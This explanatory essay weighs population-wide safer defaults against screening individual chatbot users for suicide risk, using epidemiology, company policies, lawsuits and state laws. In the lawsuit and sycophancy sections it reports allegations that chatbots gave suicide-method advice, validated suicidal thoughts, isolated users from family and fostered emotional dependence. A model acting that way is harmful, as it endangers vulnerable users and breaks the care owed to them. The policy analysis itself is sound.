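# Chatbots and self-harm: safer defaults for everyone, or finding the users at risk?

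## What the two strategies are and why chatbots raised the question

In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Elsewhere, local emergency services or a national crisis line can help.

Suicide prevention includes two strategies that differ in whom they act on. Means restriction makes a lethal method of suicide harder to reach for a whole population. For example, a city may build a barrier along a bridge, which affects every pedestrian. Screening sorts individuals by estimated risk and treats those it flags differently. For example, a clinic may give all its patients a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and offer some of them urgent appointments based on their answers. Vulnerable-user screening is screening by a company of the people who use its software, through questionnaires or automatic analysis.

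Public health has a good deal of evidence that restricting access to lethal means saves lives, but attempts to predict who will die by suicide have mostly failed. It is unclear what this implies for AI chatbots, partly because a chatbot company could follow either strategy. A bridge authority doesn't know what a pedestrian is thinking, and a clinic can't control what its patients come across at home. A chatbot company can use one update to change what its system tells everyone, and it also holds the text in which some users describe wanting to die.

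People do write such things to chatbots. Rhitu Chatterjee's NPR story *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which 3 in 10 American adults reported using digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. People use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT this way even though these are not marketed or regulated as health products.

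### What a safeguard classifies

Many chatbot safeguards depend on a classifier, a program that assigns its input to a category such as "possible self-harm". Training can build the same sorting into the chatbot itself. A safeguard that uses a classifier may or may not be a form of screening, depending on whether the company is classifying a single request, a conversation, an account or a person.

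A default is a behaviour that applies to every user without any estimate of that person's risk. For example, a chatbot that refuses to give out information on suicide methods has to recognise the request correctly, but it doesn't need to assess the sender, so a novelist, a nurse and a person in danger all get the same refusal. An alert about a particular user is a form of screening, and it works only if the system is right about that person. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes safety notifications that parents receive about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and a planned "trusted contact" feature that lets an adult name someone to be notified if that adult may need support.

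The two strategies are harder to tell apart within conversations. In 2025, OpenAI began moving sensitive ChatGPT conversations from other models to safer ones. If any talk of self-harm triggers the move, the rule is a default, like the refusal. If the company instead infers that a user is in danger and treats that user differently as a result, it is screening, even if it keeps no record of the inference after the chat. Real systems do not separate the two cleanly. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise "indirect cues or warning signs that emerge over time", and such cues are hard to see as anything except evidence about the person.

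An account carries information from one conversation to the next, such as the user's age or an earlier flag. A stricter setting for all teenage accounts sorts people by age without estimating anyone's risk, so it works like a default for that group, whereas a flag that follows one adult from chat to chat is screening. How long a flag lasts matters a good deal, because it may be out of date the same day. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describe risk as a range. It runs from non-suicidal self-injury (deliberately hurting oneself without intent to die), through suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to active planning), to an attempt. People move along this range in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation.

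Clinicians assess risk in individual patients, using structured tools such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale and weighing the answers together with the patient's history. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the most reliable indicators of future risk are earlier suicide attempts and self-injury, and most AI systems have no access to that history. Accounts also don't reliably identify individuals, since two people can share one and some users never log in.

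### How many users

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in any one week have a conversation with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

ChatGPT had passed 800 million weekly users that same month, according to the Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026), so 0.15% comes to about 1.2 million people a week. By late September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. Applying the same share to that number gives 1.8 million people a week, but the share may have changed because the models and the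 users have both changed since the estimate.

OpenAI warned that its figures "may change materially" as its definitions and methods develop, and that small differences in measurement can change the result a lot because the cases are so rare. It also said it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In its post, OpenAI did not report how many of the flagged users were false positives or how many real cases the system missed. The 0.15% estimate could therefore be too high, if it includes people who were not at risk, or too low, since it leaves out anyone who only hinted. Adding up the weekly figures would not give a yearly total, because the same people may appear in many of them.

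The estimate does support the order of magnitude. Even if it were five times too high, hundreds of thousands of people would still be writing to one product each week in terms that suggest suicidal planning or intent.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

Lawsuits brought the matter to public attention, starting in October 2024. That month, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and Google, which had ties to it. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14. Garcia alleged that he had fallen victim to one of the service's chatbots, and Fortune (2026) reports that he had held sexualised conversations with it. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge let most of her claims go forward and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot output.

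In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle the case before trial. The court dismissed it and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, but the court papers did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). Fortune found no admission of liability in the filings. Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

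Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him advice about methods and isolated him from the people close to him. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), in a Minnesota law journal, presents the allegation about methods alongside similar ones. The parents also allege, as Fortune (2025) reported, that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become and did not end them. They are thus complaining separately about what ChatGPT would tell anybody and about what OpenAI did after its systems had picked out their son.

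OpenAI disputes nearly all of this. Its answer to the court said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company blamed any harm at least partly on his "misuse" of the product and cited terms of use that forbid asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the parents had quoted selectively from chats that need more context. If the count of 100 referrals is right, it supports OpenAI's defense but also shows that repeated referrals were not enough.

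Sophie Rottenberg's death in February 2025 is often mentioned alongside these cases, but her parents chose not to sue. Rottenberg was 29 and had a therapist, but she had not told the therapist, her parents or her best friend that she was suicidal. After her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop, in which she had described over several months what she was going through. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 line to her, but NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted it.

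The litigation has grown quickly since. In February 2026 a judge brought twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). Some of the plaintiffs are living users who allege other psychological harm. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, in a process that could last years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge now in charge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead counsel (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Parents in North Carolina have also sued Google over its Gemini chatbot on school laptops, alleging that it coached their 13-year-old daughter on a suicide plan (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled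 Suicide Plot*).

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, and they list suicide among the harms. A court could probably decide that charge without ruling on what caused any one death.

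As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a death in any of these cases. The parties contest the link between the chats and the deaths, which is hard to prove for a single person. Perhaps a million or more people a week write to ChatGPT in these terms, and some of them would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A transcript from the weeks before a death therefore does not show that the chatbot contributed. It does not rule this out either, because a conversation can make things worse for someone who was already ill.

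Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that even among people already at high risk, three or four in every hundred would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

### Four ways a chatbot might do harm

The families' accounts mix several kinds of harm that call for different remedies. The simplest is when a chatbot gives a user information about methods. The Raines allege this, and so do other plaintiffs in the California proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A single reply can cause this harm, and a refusal that applies to everyone is meant to prevent that reply.

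Encouragement or validation is harder to trace to one message. The plaintiffs in California allege that ChatGPT endorsed suicidal ideation. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced one of the newest suits, which it helped bring. In it, the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into months of philosophical conversation that ended in his death. They describe him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems. If they are right, a questionnaire at the start would not have detected any risk, but a system that followed his conversations might have.

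A chatbot might also discourage someone from telling other people. The Raines allege this, and Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR she believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. But in its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI says Adam wrote to ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. This allegation is about what the replies steered a user towards, so in principle the transcripts can help settle it.

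They help less with the last kind of harm, in which the chatbot takes the place of human contact. Lawyers for the families who asked for the California cases to be coordinated blame the product's design, citing a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, and round-the-clock availability that could supplant human relationships. There is no request to refuse, and every reply might be kind and sensible even though the user has stopped calling anyone. A company could change the design for everybody, by limiting what the system remembers or making it less like a friend, or it could look for the users who have come to depend on it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share as for suicidal planning or intent, though it noted that its categories overlap.

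## The case for safer defaults for every user

The main argument for safer defaults comes from the study of heart disease. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the London epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose compared two ways of preventing illness. The "high-risk" strategy is to find the people most likely to fall ill and treat them. The population strategy is to change something for everybody, such as the national diet, which lowers the average risk a little. Rose argued that the population strategy can prevent more illness, even though it does less for any one person, because many people at low risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk.

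One of Rose's examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest individual risk, but they had only 1% of births and 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, less than one in a thousand, but about half of the affected babies, because they had most of the births.

Rose also doubted that doctors could pick out the right people. In a British heart disease project, 2% of the men had both the usual risk factors and early signs of heart disease. About 22% of these high-risk men had a heart attack within five years, compared with 4% of all the men. But most of the high-risk men did not have one, and 88% of the heart attacks happened to men outside that group.

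A cause that affects everyone is easy to miss. Rose pointed out that if everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing patients with healthy people would conclude that lung cancer was genetic. Similarly, if a chatbot flatters all its users, researchers comparing users who died with those who did not might find differences in illness or isolation but miss the flattery.

### How concentrated the risk is

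Whether Rose's argument works for chatbots depends on how much of the risk falls on users the company could identify. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users and the company flags 0.15% of them, or 15,000 people. OpenAI estimated that this share of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose also that one in 100,000 of the other users will die by suicide over some period, or about 100 people. If the flagged users have 100 times that risk, 15 of them will die, accounting for 13% of all the deaths. If they have 1,000 times that risk, 150 of them will die, accounting for 60%.

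If a company flags a fraction *f* of its users, and flagged users have *R* times the risk of the rest, the flagged users' share of the deaths is *fR* / (*fR* + 1 − *f*). With *f* at 0.0015, they account for half of the deaths when *R* is about 670.

The table below uses these numbers to compare two hypothetical policies. One is a screening programme that halves the risk of every flagged user, and the other is a default that cuts every user's risk by 10%.

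| Risk of flagged users, compared with the rest | Deaths among flagged users | Deaths among the rest | Deaths prevented by screening | Deaths prevented by the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 15 | 100 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 times | 150 | 100 | 75 | 25 |

The safer default prevents more deaths than targeting flagged users in the first row, but far fewer in the second. With these effect sizes, the two policies prevent the same number of deaths when flagged users account for a fifth of the deaths, which happens at a ratio of about 170.

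The real ratio for chatbot users is unknown, but Litman's estimate, which Saltz and Leibowicz quote, gives a very rough guide. It puts deaths by suicide at three or four in every hundred high-risk people over two years, or a yearly risk of 1.5% to 2%. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so the risk in Litman's group is roughly 100 to 150 times the ordinary risk, which is close to the tie. But a user who writes to a chatbot about suicide may be in more or less danger than the people in Litman's group. The answer also depends on how long a flag lasts. A flag that expires after a week would not cover a death two months later, while one that lasts for years would cover many more people, most of whom have recovered.

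The 10% figure probably overstates what defaults can do. A default that only stops the chatbot from doing harm can't prevent more deaths than the chatbot contributes to, and nobody has established how many that is. If chatbots contribute to 1% of their users' suicides, such a default can prevent at most 1% of them, and the screening programme prevents more deaths in both rows. The assumption that screening halves the risk of everyone flagged is also optimistic.

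Some diseases have a high-risk group that is easy to find. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose's paper, Marmot (2001) notes that 95% of the lung cancer deaths in a study of British civil servants were among smokers. A programme aimed only at smokers could therefore have reached nearly all the people who died. Even so, most smokers do not die of lung cancer, and age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation in lung cancer deaths between individuals.

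### Why a delay might save a life

Defenders of safer defaults add that suicidal crises are often brief. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how someone may move towards a crisis and back in a single conversation. If a lethal method is hard to reach at the worst moment, the person may get through the crisis. An obstacle can therefore save a life even if a determined person could eventually get past it. Because the obstacle is there for every user, nobody has to work out who is in danger.

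Safer defaults matter most for people who disclose nothing. Marmot compares two ways of dealing with dirty water in a village. Health workers can advise families to boil it, or engineers can supply clean water, which also protects families who would have ignored the advice. Similarly, a safer default protects a user who has never mentioned suicide to anyone, including the chatbot. Screening can't do this, because it needs some sign of risk to detect. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that people whom an assessment labels "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they never expressed. The nonprofit Partnership on AI adds in *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* that any assessment has low predictive power for real-world suicide and self-harm.

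The argument for safer defaults is weak where it assumes that a chatbot's refusal will delay self-harm. A refusal causes a delay only if the user doesn't quickly find the same information elsewhere, and information is much easier to find than a second bridge when a barrier blocks the first.

The delay argument also applies only to information about methods. Any harm from flattery and emotional dependence would happen over weeks or months, and limits on them are meant to stop a crisis from developing. The case for those limits has to rest on Rose's other idea, that it is better to remove a cause from everybody's surroundings than to look for the people it will hurt.

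### The defaults that people propose or use

The Jed Foundation, an American nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, has published one of the fullest lists of safer defaults. Its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* addresses every company that builds or deploys AI for young people. It asks that chatbots never share information about methods of self-harm, however the user frames the request, and that they redirect the user to real-world help every time. Withholding information about methods is the default closest to means restriction, and it deals with the simplest of the harms that families allege.

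OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, forbids them to "encourage or enable self-harm". The rule is at the document's "root" level, so neither developers nor users can override it.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document Anthropic uses to train its chatbot, Claude, the company writes that Claude should probably follow safe-messaging guidelines on suicide by default when the business deploying it might want a conservative approach. Anthropic allows exceptions because refusing a legitimate request can be unhelpful and paternalistic, but it acknowledges that an answer could harm a user at risk. This default is weaker than the Jed Foundation's rule because its protection depends partly on Claude judging the situation correctly.

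Other defaults deal with encouragement and secrecy. Anthropic's protocol for conversations about suicide commits it to preventing content that promotes suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The Jed Foundation says a chatbot must never encourage young people to hide their distress from parents or other trusted adults, and should help them tell a different adult if home is unsafe. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes safeguards that make its models take extra care when teenagers ask them to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. If the Raines are right that ChatGPT isolated their son, these rules would have mattered most in his case.

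Avoiding bad replies does little for someone who has stopped talking to other people, so the companies also tell their models to point users towards human help. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the assistant had to tell users at risk that they are not alone and that people and resources can help, and urge them to get immediate help if the danger was imminent. It could never change the subject or quit a conversation about mental health, which ruled out a hard stop, a response that ends or refuses the conversation and shows only a crisis line. The Jed Foundation agrees, and criticises platforms that respond to young people showing signs of risk by "abandoning or shutting them out".

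Some safer defaults apply even to users who show no distress. In an announcement included in *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI described a new root-level section of the company's rules for its models, on keeping people connected to the wider world. Under it, the models should avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic's constitution similarly allows Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares whether the person has other good sources of support.

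Anthropic shows a banner with helplines on Claude.ai. According to the company's *Protecting well being of users*, a classifier scans active conversations and triggers the banner when it detects possible suicidal ideation or fiction centred on suicide. The company's protocol also covers users who want to help somebody else. A novelist and a worried friend may therefore see the same banner as a person in danger, which makes the banner nearly a default.

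### Flattery, companionship and long conversations

Rose's argument probably applies best to sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true or would help them. Most users see some of it, and for most it does little damage. But if someone believes their family would be better off without them, a chatbot's agreement could be dangerous. Training a model to be less sycophantic changes its replies to both kinds of user, so the company doesn't need to tell them apart.

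The change is difficult to make, though. Anthropic reports a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. When it trained one of its models to push back more, the pushback sometimes felt excessive to the user in testing. Partnership on AI lists validation without sycophancy among the problems companies have not solved. A person in distress needs the chatbot to take their feelings seriously, and it is hard to do that in every reply for months without ever seeming to agree that things are hopeless.

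Limits on companionship go further. The Jed Foundation would ban emotionally responsive chatbots for anyone under 18, arguing that they delay help-seeking and undermine real relationships. It would also let adults use relationship role play only to practise skills such as communication, not to simulate friendship, romance or therapy. That would remove some companies' main product. OpenAI has adopted narrower limits for teenagers. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

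Of the defaults discussed here, only these limits and those that restrict time are aimed at chatbots replacing human contact. OpenAI shows break reminders during long sessions. The Jed Foundation wants systems to reset or pause late at night and in high-risk situations, and wants companies to switch off streaks and personalised notifications for young users. Reminders are easy to dismiss, so they seem unlikely to do much for someone who depends on the chatbot. Removing the features that draw people back looks more promising, because it doesn't rely on the user's willpower.

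Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation gets longer. In Anthropic's tests in late 2025, its models responded appropriately less often in conversations of several turns than to single messages. The Jed Foundation asks for the same protection in the fiftieth exchange as in the first.

OpenAI has done more than keep its safeguards consistent. *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes training ChatGPT to connect an ordinary-looking request with earlier signs of distress. If this works, it is more useful than a fixed rule, but it offers no extra protection to users who show no such signs.

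### When the user's age is unknown

OpenAI has a second set of defaults for teenagers, which it ties to its Teen Safety Blueprint. Its rules for under-18s make four commitments:

- to put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals
- to encourage offline relationships and support
- to treat teenagers neither as adults nor with condescension
- to be transparent about what they can expect

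OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* asks policymakers to require AI providers, including OpenAI's competitors, to offer age-appropriate experiences and adopt safety policies for under-18s.

It is hard to know which users are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from their stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, and patterns of use. Accounts that appear to belong to teenagers get extra protection against content such as romantic role play and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI applies the same protections when it isn't confident about someone's age. An adult in this position can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service.

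This applies Rose's reasoning to uncertainty about a user's age. OpenAI has chosen to risk wrongly restricting more adults, who lose some content and have to take a selfie, so that it mistakenly gives fewer teenagers the adult version. Because the system goes by age, it can protect a 15-year-old who shows no sign of being unhappy.

OpenAI's safer default has not worked as well as the company's description implies. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. After the launch, ChatGPT still missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. Test accounts with an adult age never moved to the teen version, despite clear signs that the user was a child. The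 institute is part of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, and the institute gets some of its funding from industry. Its results are stronger evidence against OpenAI's implementation than against the idea itself, but a safer setting for people of unknown age cannot protect them if the system wrongly treats their age as known.

### What a default cannot do

A default shapes the replies a user gets, but it can't contact anyone, and it has no further effect once the user closes the chat. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line to Sophie Rottenberg, for example, but it was up to her whether to use it.

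The Jed Foundation doesn't think defaults are enough either. In its letter, it asks for systems that detect acute distress, hand the user over to a crisis service, and send a supportive message 24 to 72 hours later. It also wants these systems to tighten their safeguards as a user becomes more vulnerable. To do any of this, a company has to decide which users need it.

Safer defaults also affect people who are at no risk. A measure that brings a large benefit to the population offers little to each person who takes part, which Rose called the prevention paradox. Most people who put up with a refusal or a less friendly chatbot will gain nothing from it and may resent it. A company that depends on keeping its users has a reason to weaken such a default, especially as nobody can identify the people it saved.

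Small harms add up in the same way. Rose cited a trial of a cholesterol drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though its fatal complications affected only about one patient in a thousand each year. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so a default that seriously harmed one user in a million would harm more than 1,000 people.

For this reason Rose asked for less proof of safety when a measure removes an abnormal exposure, such as smoking, than when it adds a new protection, such as a drug. By that standard, a company needs only fairly modest evidence to make its chatbot less flattering, because it introduced the flattery itself. Banners and break reminders are additions, so the company needs evidence that they don't put people off or drive them away.

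Rose thought that many diseases would need both strategies for a long time, and that doctors should keep protecting susceptible individuals as long as the underlying causes remained unknown or out of control. A chatbot company controls what its product says, but not most of the reasons people become suicidal. So even on Rose's view, it has some reason to look for users in danger.

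## The case for finding the users at risk

Supporters of screening for vulnerable users start from cases like that of Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT. If someone has confided only in a chatbot, nobody else can respond, and a safer reply can't bring another person into the conversation.

This may happen more often where human help is hard to get. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026), a briefing from the British crisis charity, reports that more people in the UK are using chatbots for their mental health, often because of long waits for National Health Service treatment. According to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *AMA urges safeguards for AI mental health tools* (2026), the American Medical Association wrote to Congress in April 2026 that well-designed tools could help patients who struggle to get care, but that the lack of safety protocols poses serious risks. Some people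 on waiting lists are seriously ill, and while they wait they may talk to a chatbot more than to any clinician.

### Matching the response to the danger

Clinicians don't respond to all suicidal thoughts in the same way. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, sorted posts from an online suicide forum into four levels that draw on the Columbia scale, and described what a clinician would do at each:

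- If a post mentions suicide but shows no personal risk, as when a worried friend writes, general resources are enough.
- Hopelessness or passive thoughts of death call for direct engagement, a safety plan and a follow-up appointment.
- Active thoughts with signs of planning call for a prompt evaluation and advice on keeping lethal means out of reach.
- A recent or imminent attempt is a psychiatric emergency.

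Advice on lethal means applies means restriction to a single household, and somebody has to know which household needs it.

Krishnan and colleagues argue that a system that cannot tell levels of risk apart has two bad options. It can treat every disclosure as an emergency, which would exhaust crisis services and subject people at low risk to needless escalation. Or it can give everyone the same mild response, such as a helpline banner, which may not be enough for someone in immediate danger.

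Software can make these distinctions only roughly so far. Krishnan and colleagues compared automatic tools with a psychiatrist's ratings of 516 posts, using a score that counts both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 means no mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.86 at separating the two lower severity levels from the two higher ones, but only about 0.40 at telling all four apart, and it put too many posts in the most severe level. Language models did better, scoring 0.56, when their instructions defined each level in clinical terms. The psychiatrist who rated the posts also wrote those instructions, which may have raised the models' scores. Every post came from a suicide forum, so the test can't show whether the tools would find such messages among ordinary conversations.

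### Leaving other users alone

Screening can also spare most people from restrictions they don't need. If OpenAI restricted only the 0.15% of users in its weekly estimate, the other 99.85% would keep the full product that week. A novelist among them could still get help with a story about self-harm, and none of them would have to accept a colder chatbot to protect someone else.

Ambrose (2026) makes this argument about the law in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose recommends parental controls, industry standards and "targeted safeguards" for documented harms, and criticises blanket bans, content restrictions and age verification as ideas that have already failed on social media.

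California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar choice in October 2025. He signed a bill that requires companies to watch for signs of suicidal ideation, but vetoed AB 1064, which child advocates thought would protect children better (CalMatters, 2025). In his veto message, reproduced by the California Legislature, he supported the aim of AB 1064 but objected to its "broad restrictions on the use of conversational AI tools".

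Targeting also suits the companies, because it leaves their product unchanged for most customers. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are also trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products are exempt. The case for targeting could still be right, but it depends on the ordinary product being safe for everyone the company doesn't flag. That is plausible for a single factual question, but much less so for flattery or emotional dependence, which may be what puts a user at risk in the first place.

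### What a company owes once it knows

Most people would say that if you learn someone is in danger and can help without much sacrifice, you should. A chatbot company has a closer connection to the person than a passer-by does, because it built the product, makes money from its use, and designed replies that encourage people to keep talking. The Raines appeal to this intuition when they fault OpenAI for not acting on what its systems had detected.

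Legislators have made the same appeal. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026), Senator Lori Urso, a sponsor of the state's law, said that chatbots had encouraged distressed people to harm themselves or had "not appropriately discouraged" them. Blaming a company for the second failure requires believing that it owed the user some help, beyond not harming them.

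A company might answer that it doesn't know a user is in danger just because a classifier gave a message a high score. Probably no employee has read the message, and the score may be wrong. This answer has some merit, but if a duty to help begins only when a company knows of the danger, the company can avoid the duty by not screening messages. Supporters of screening therefore have a reason to want a law that requires it.

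The duty also has to be proportionate to what the company has learned. A single ambiguous sentence might justify a gentle question, but hardly a call to the user's family, which could do a lot of harm if the user was only quoting a song.

### Asking every user before they start

Letters in the Guardian in April 2026 called for a more direct method, in which people fill in a mental health questionnaire before they use a chatbot. The letters named the PHQ-9, which measures the severity of depression, and the Columbia scale, which assesses suicide risk.

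The PHQ-9 is a nine-item depression questionnaire that asks how often, over the past two weeks, a person has had symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep or loss of interest. One item covers thoughts of death or self-harm. Kurt Kroenke and colleagues validated it in 2001 with about 6,000 patients at American primary care and gynaecology clinics, for detecting depression and measuring its severity but not for predicting suicide. A person can score high without having any suicidal thoughts, or score low while in a sudden crisis.

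The Columbia scale consists of direct questions about the wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts, intention and planning, and any past attempts or preparations. Kelly Posner and colleagues tested it in 2011 with three groups: adolescents who had attempted suicide, depressed adolescents in a treatment trial, and adults who had come to an emergency department for psychiatric reasons. All of these people were already in contact with clinicians, who could act on a worrying answer the same day. These results don't show how well the questions would work on a chatbot's sign-up form, where most people would want help with unrelated tasks such as spreadsheets.

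One advantage of a questionnaire over automatic analysis is that users know the company is assessing them and can decline. It also doesn't depend on users bringing up suicide. But people may lie if they expect to lose access for answering honestly, and the answers go out of date quickly. Researchers who want more current answers send participants short surveys several times a day, a method called ecological momentary assessment. Hanson notes in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, that participation varies with study design and population. Few chatbot users seem likely to keep answering surveys that often.

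Screening before use would also oblige the company to act on the results. If it found thousands of people at risk each day and only showed them a phone number, it could have shown the number to everyone without screening anyone.

### What the state laws require

Legislators have mostly chosen detection during conversations instead. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted 11 American states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, and a bill in Hawaii was awaiting the governor's signature. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states that year.

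New York's law took effect first, in November 2025. It requires companies that offer AI companions to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm and to refer users to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) (SB 243) took effect next, in January 2026. Three more laws take effect in January 2027: the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) (SB 5), and Washington's HB 2225. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares the Washington law with those of California and Oregon. The table shows what each of the four laws requires.

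| Law | What the operator must look for | Standard | What must follow | Who enforces it | What the operator must publish or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Expressions of suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation | Referral to crisis services | Injured people, through lawsuits | Its protocol and, from July 2027, a yearly report to the state |
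| Oregon SB 1546 | Suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | "Evidence-based methods" | Referral to 988 or, for under-25s, a youth line; further intervention, based on "clinical best practices", if the user continues | Injured people, through lawsuits | Its protocol and a yearly count of referrals |
| Washington HB 2225 | Expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | "Reasonable methods" | Referral to crisis services | The attorney general and private plaintiffs | Its protocol and a yearly count of referrals |
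| Connecticut SB 5 | Expressions "clearly indicating" a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence | "Evidence-based methods" | Referral to mental health resources, including 988; if the user repeats the expression, a referral consistent with "clinical best practices" | The attorney general only | Its protocol |

In all four states, a user's words trigger the basic referral, so it is closer to a default than the laws' supporters or critics tend to suggest.

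Oregon's law goes further towards screening. It covers "intent" as well as ideation, and Gluck thinks this may require companies to assess signs that a user may act, as well as expressions of distress. The law also requires "additional intervention" if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, so the chatbot has to keep track of that person for at least part of a conversation. The law does not define the intervention. A company could probably comply by offering a more detailed conversation about getting help, but a court might expect more.

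Connecticut's initial duty is easier to meet because the operator has to detect only expressions that clearly indicate a risk. It may be able to ignore hints and ambiguous remarks, which would leave out people who find it hard to say what they mean.

California, Oregon and Connecticut don't define "evidence-based methods". California's SB 243 also leaves unclear what the phrase applies to. It appears in the section on yearly reports, which doesn't require companies to measure suicidal ideation, but not in the section that requires crisis referrals. A company could argue that its referrals don't have to meet the standard, though a court might well disagree.

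Companies that break the rules could face many small claims. California and Oregon both let an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The plaintiff still has to show that the violation caused an injury, a difficulty the families suing OpenAI also face.

### What California will learn from the reports

From 1 July 2027, operators in California must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year, its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, and its protocols for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicidal ideation or actions with users. The reports may not include personal information about users. The office will post data from them online.

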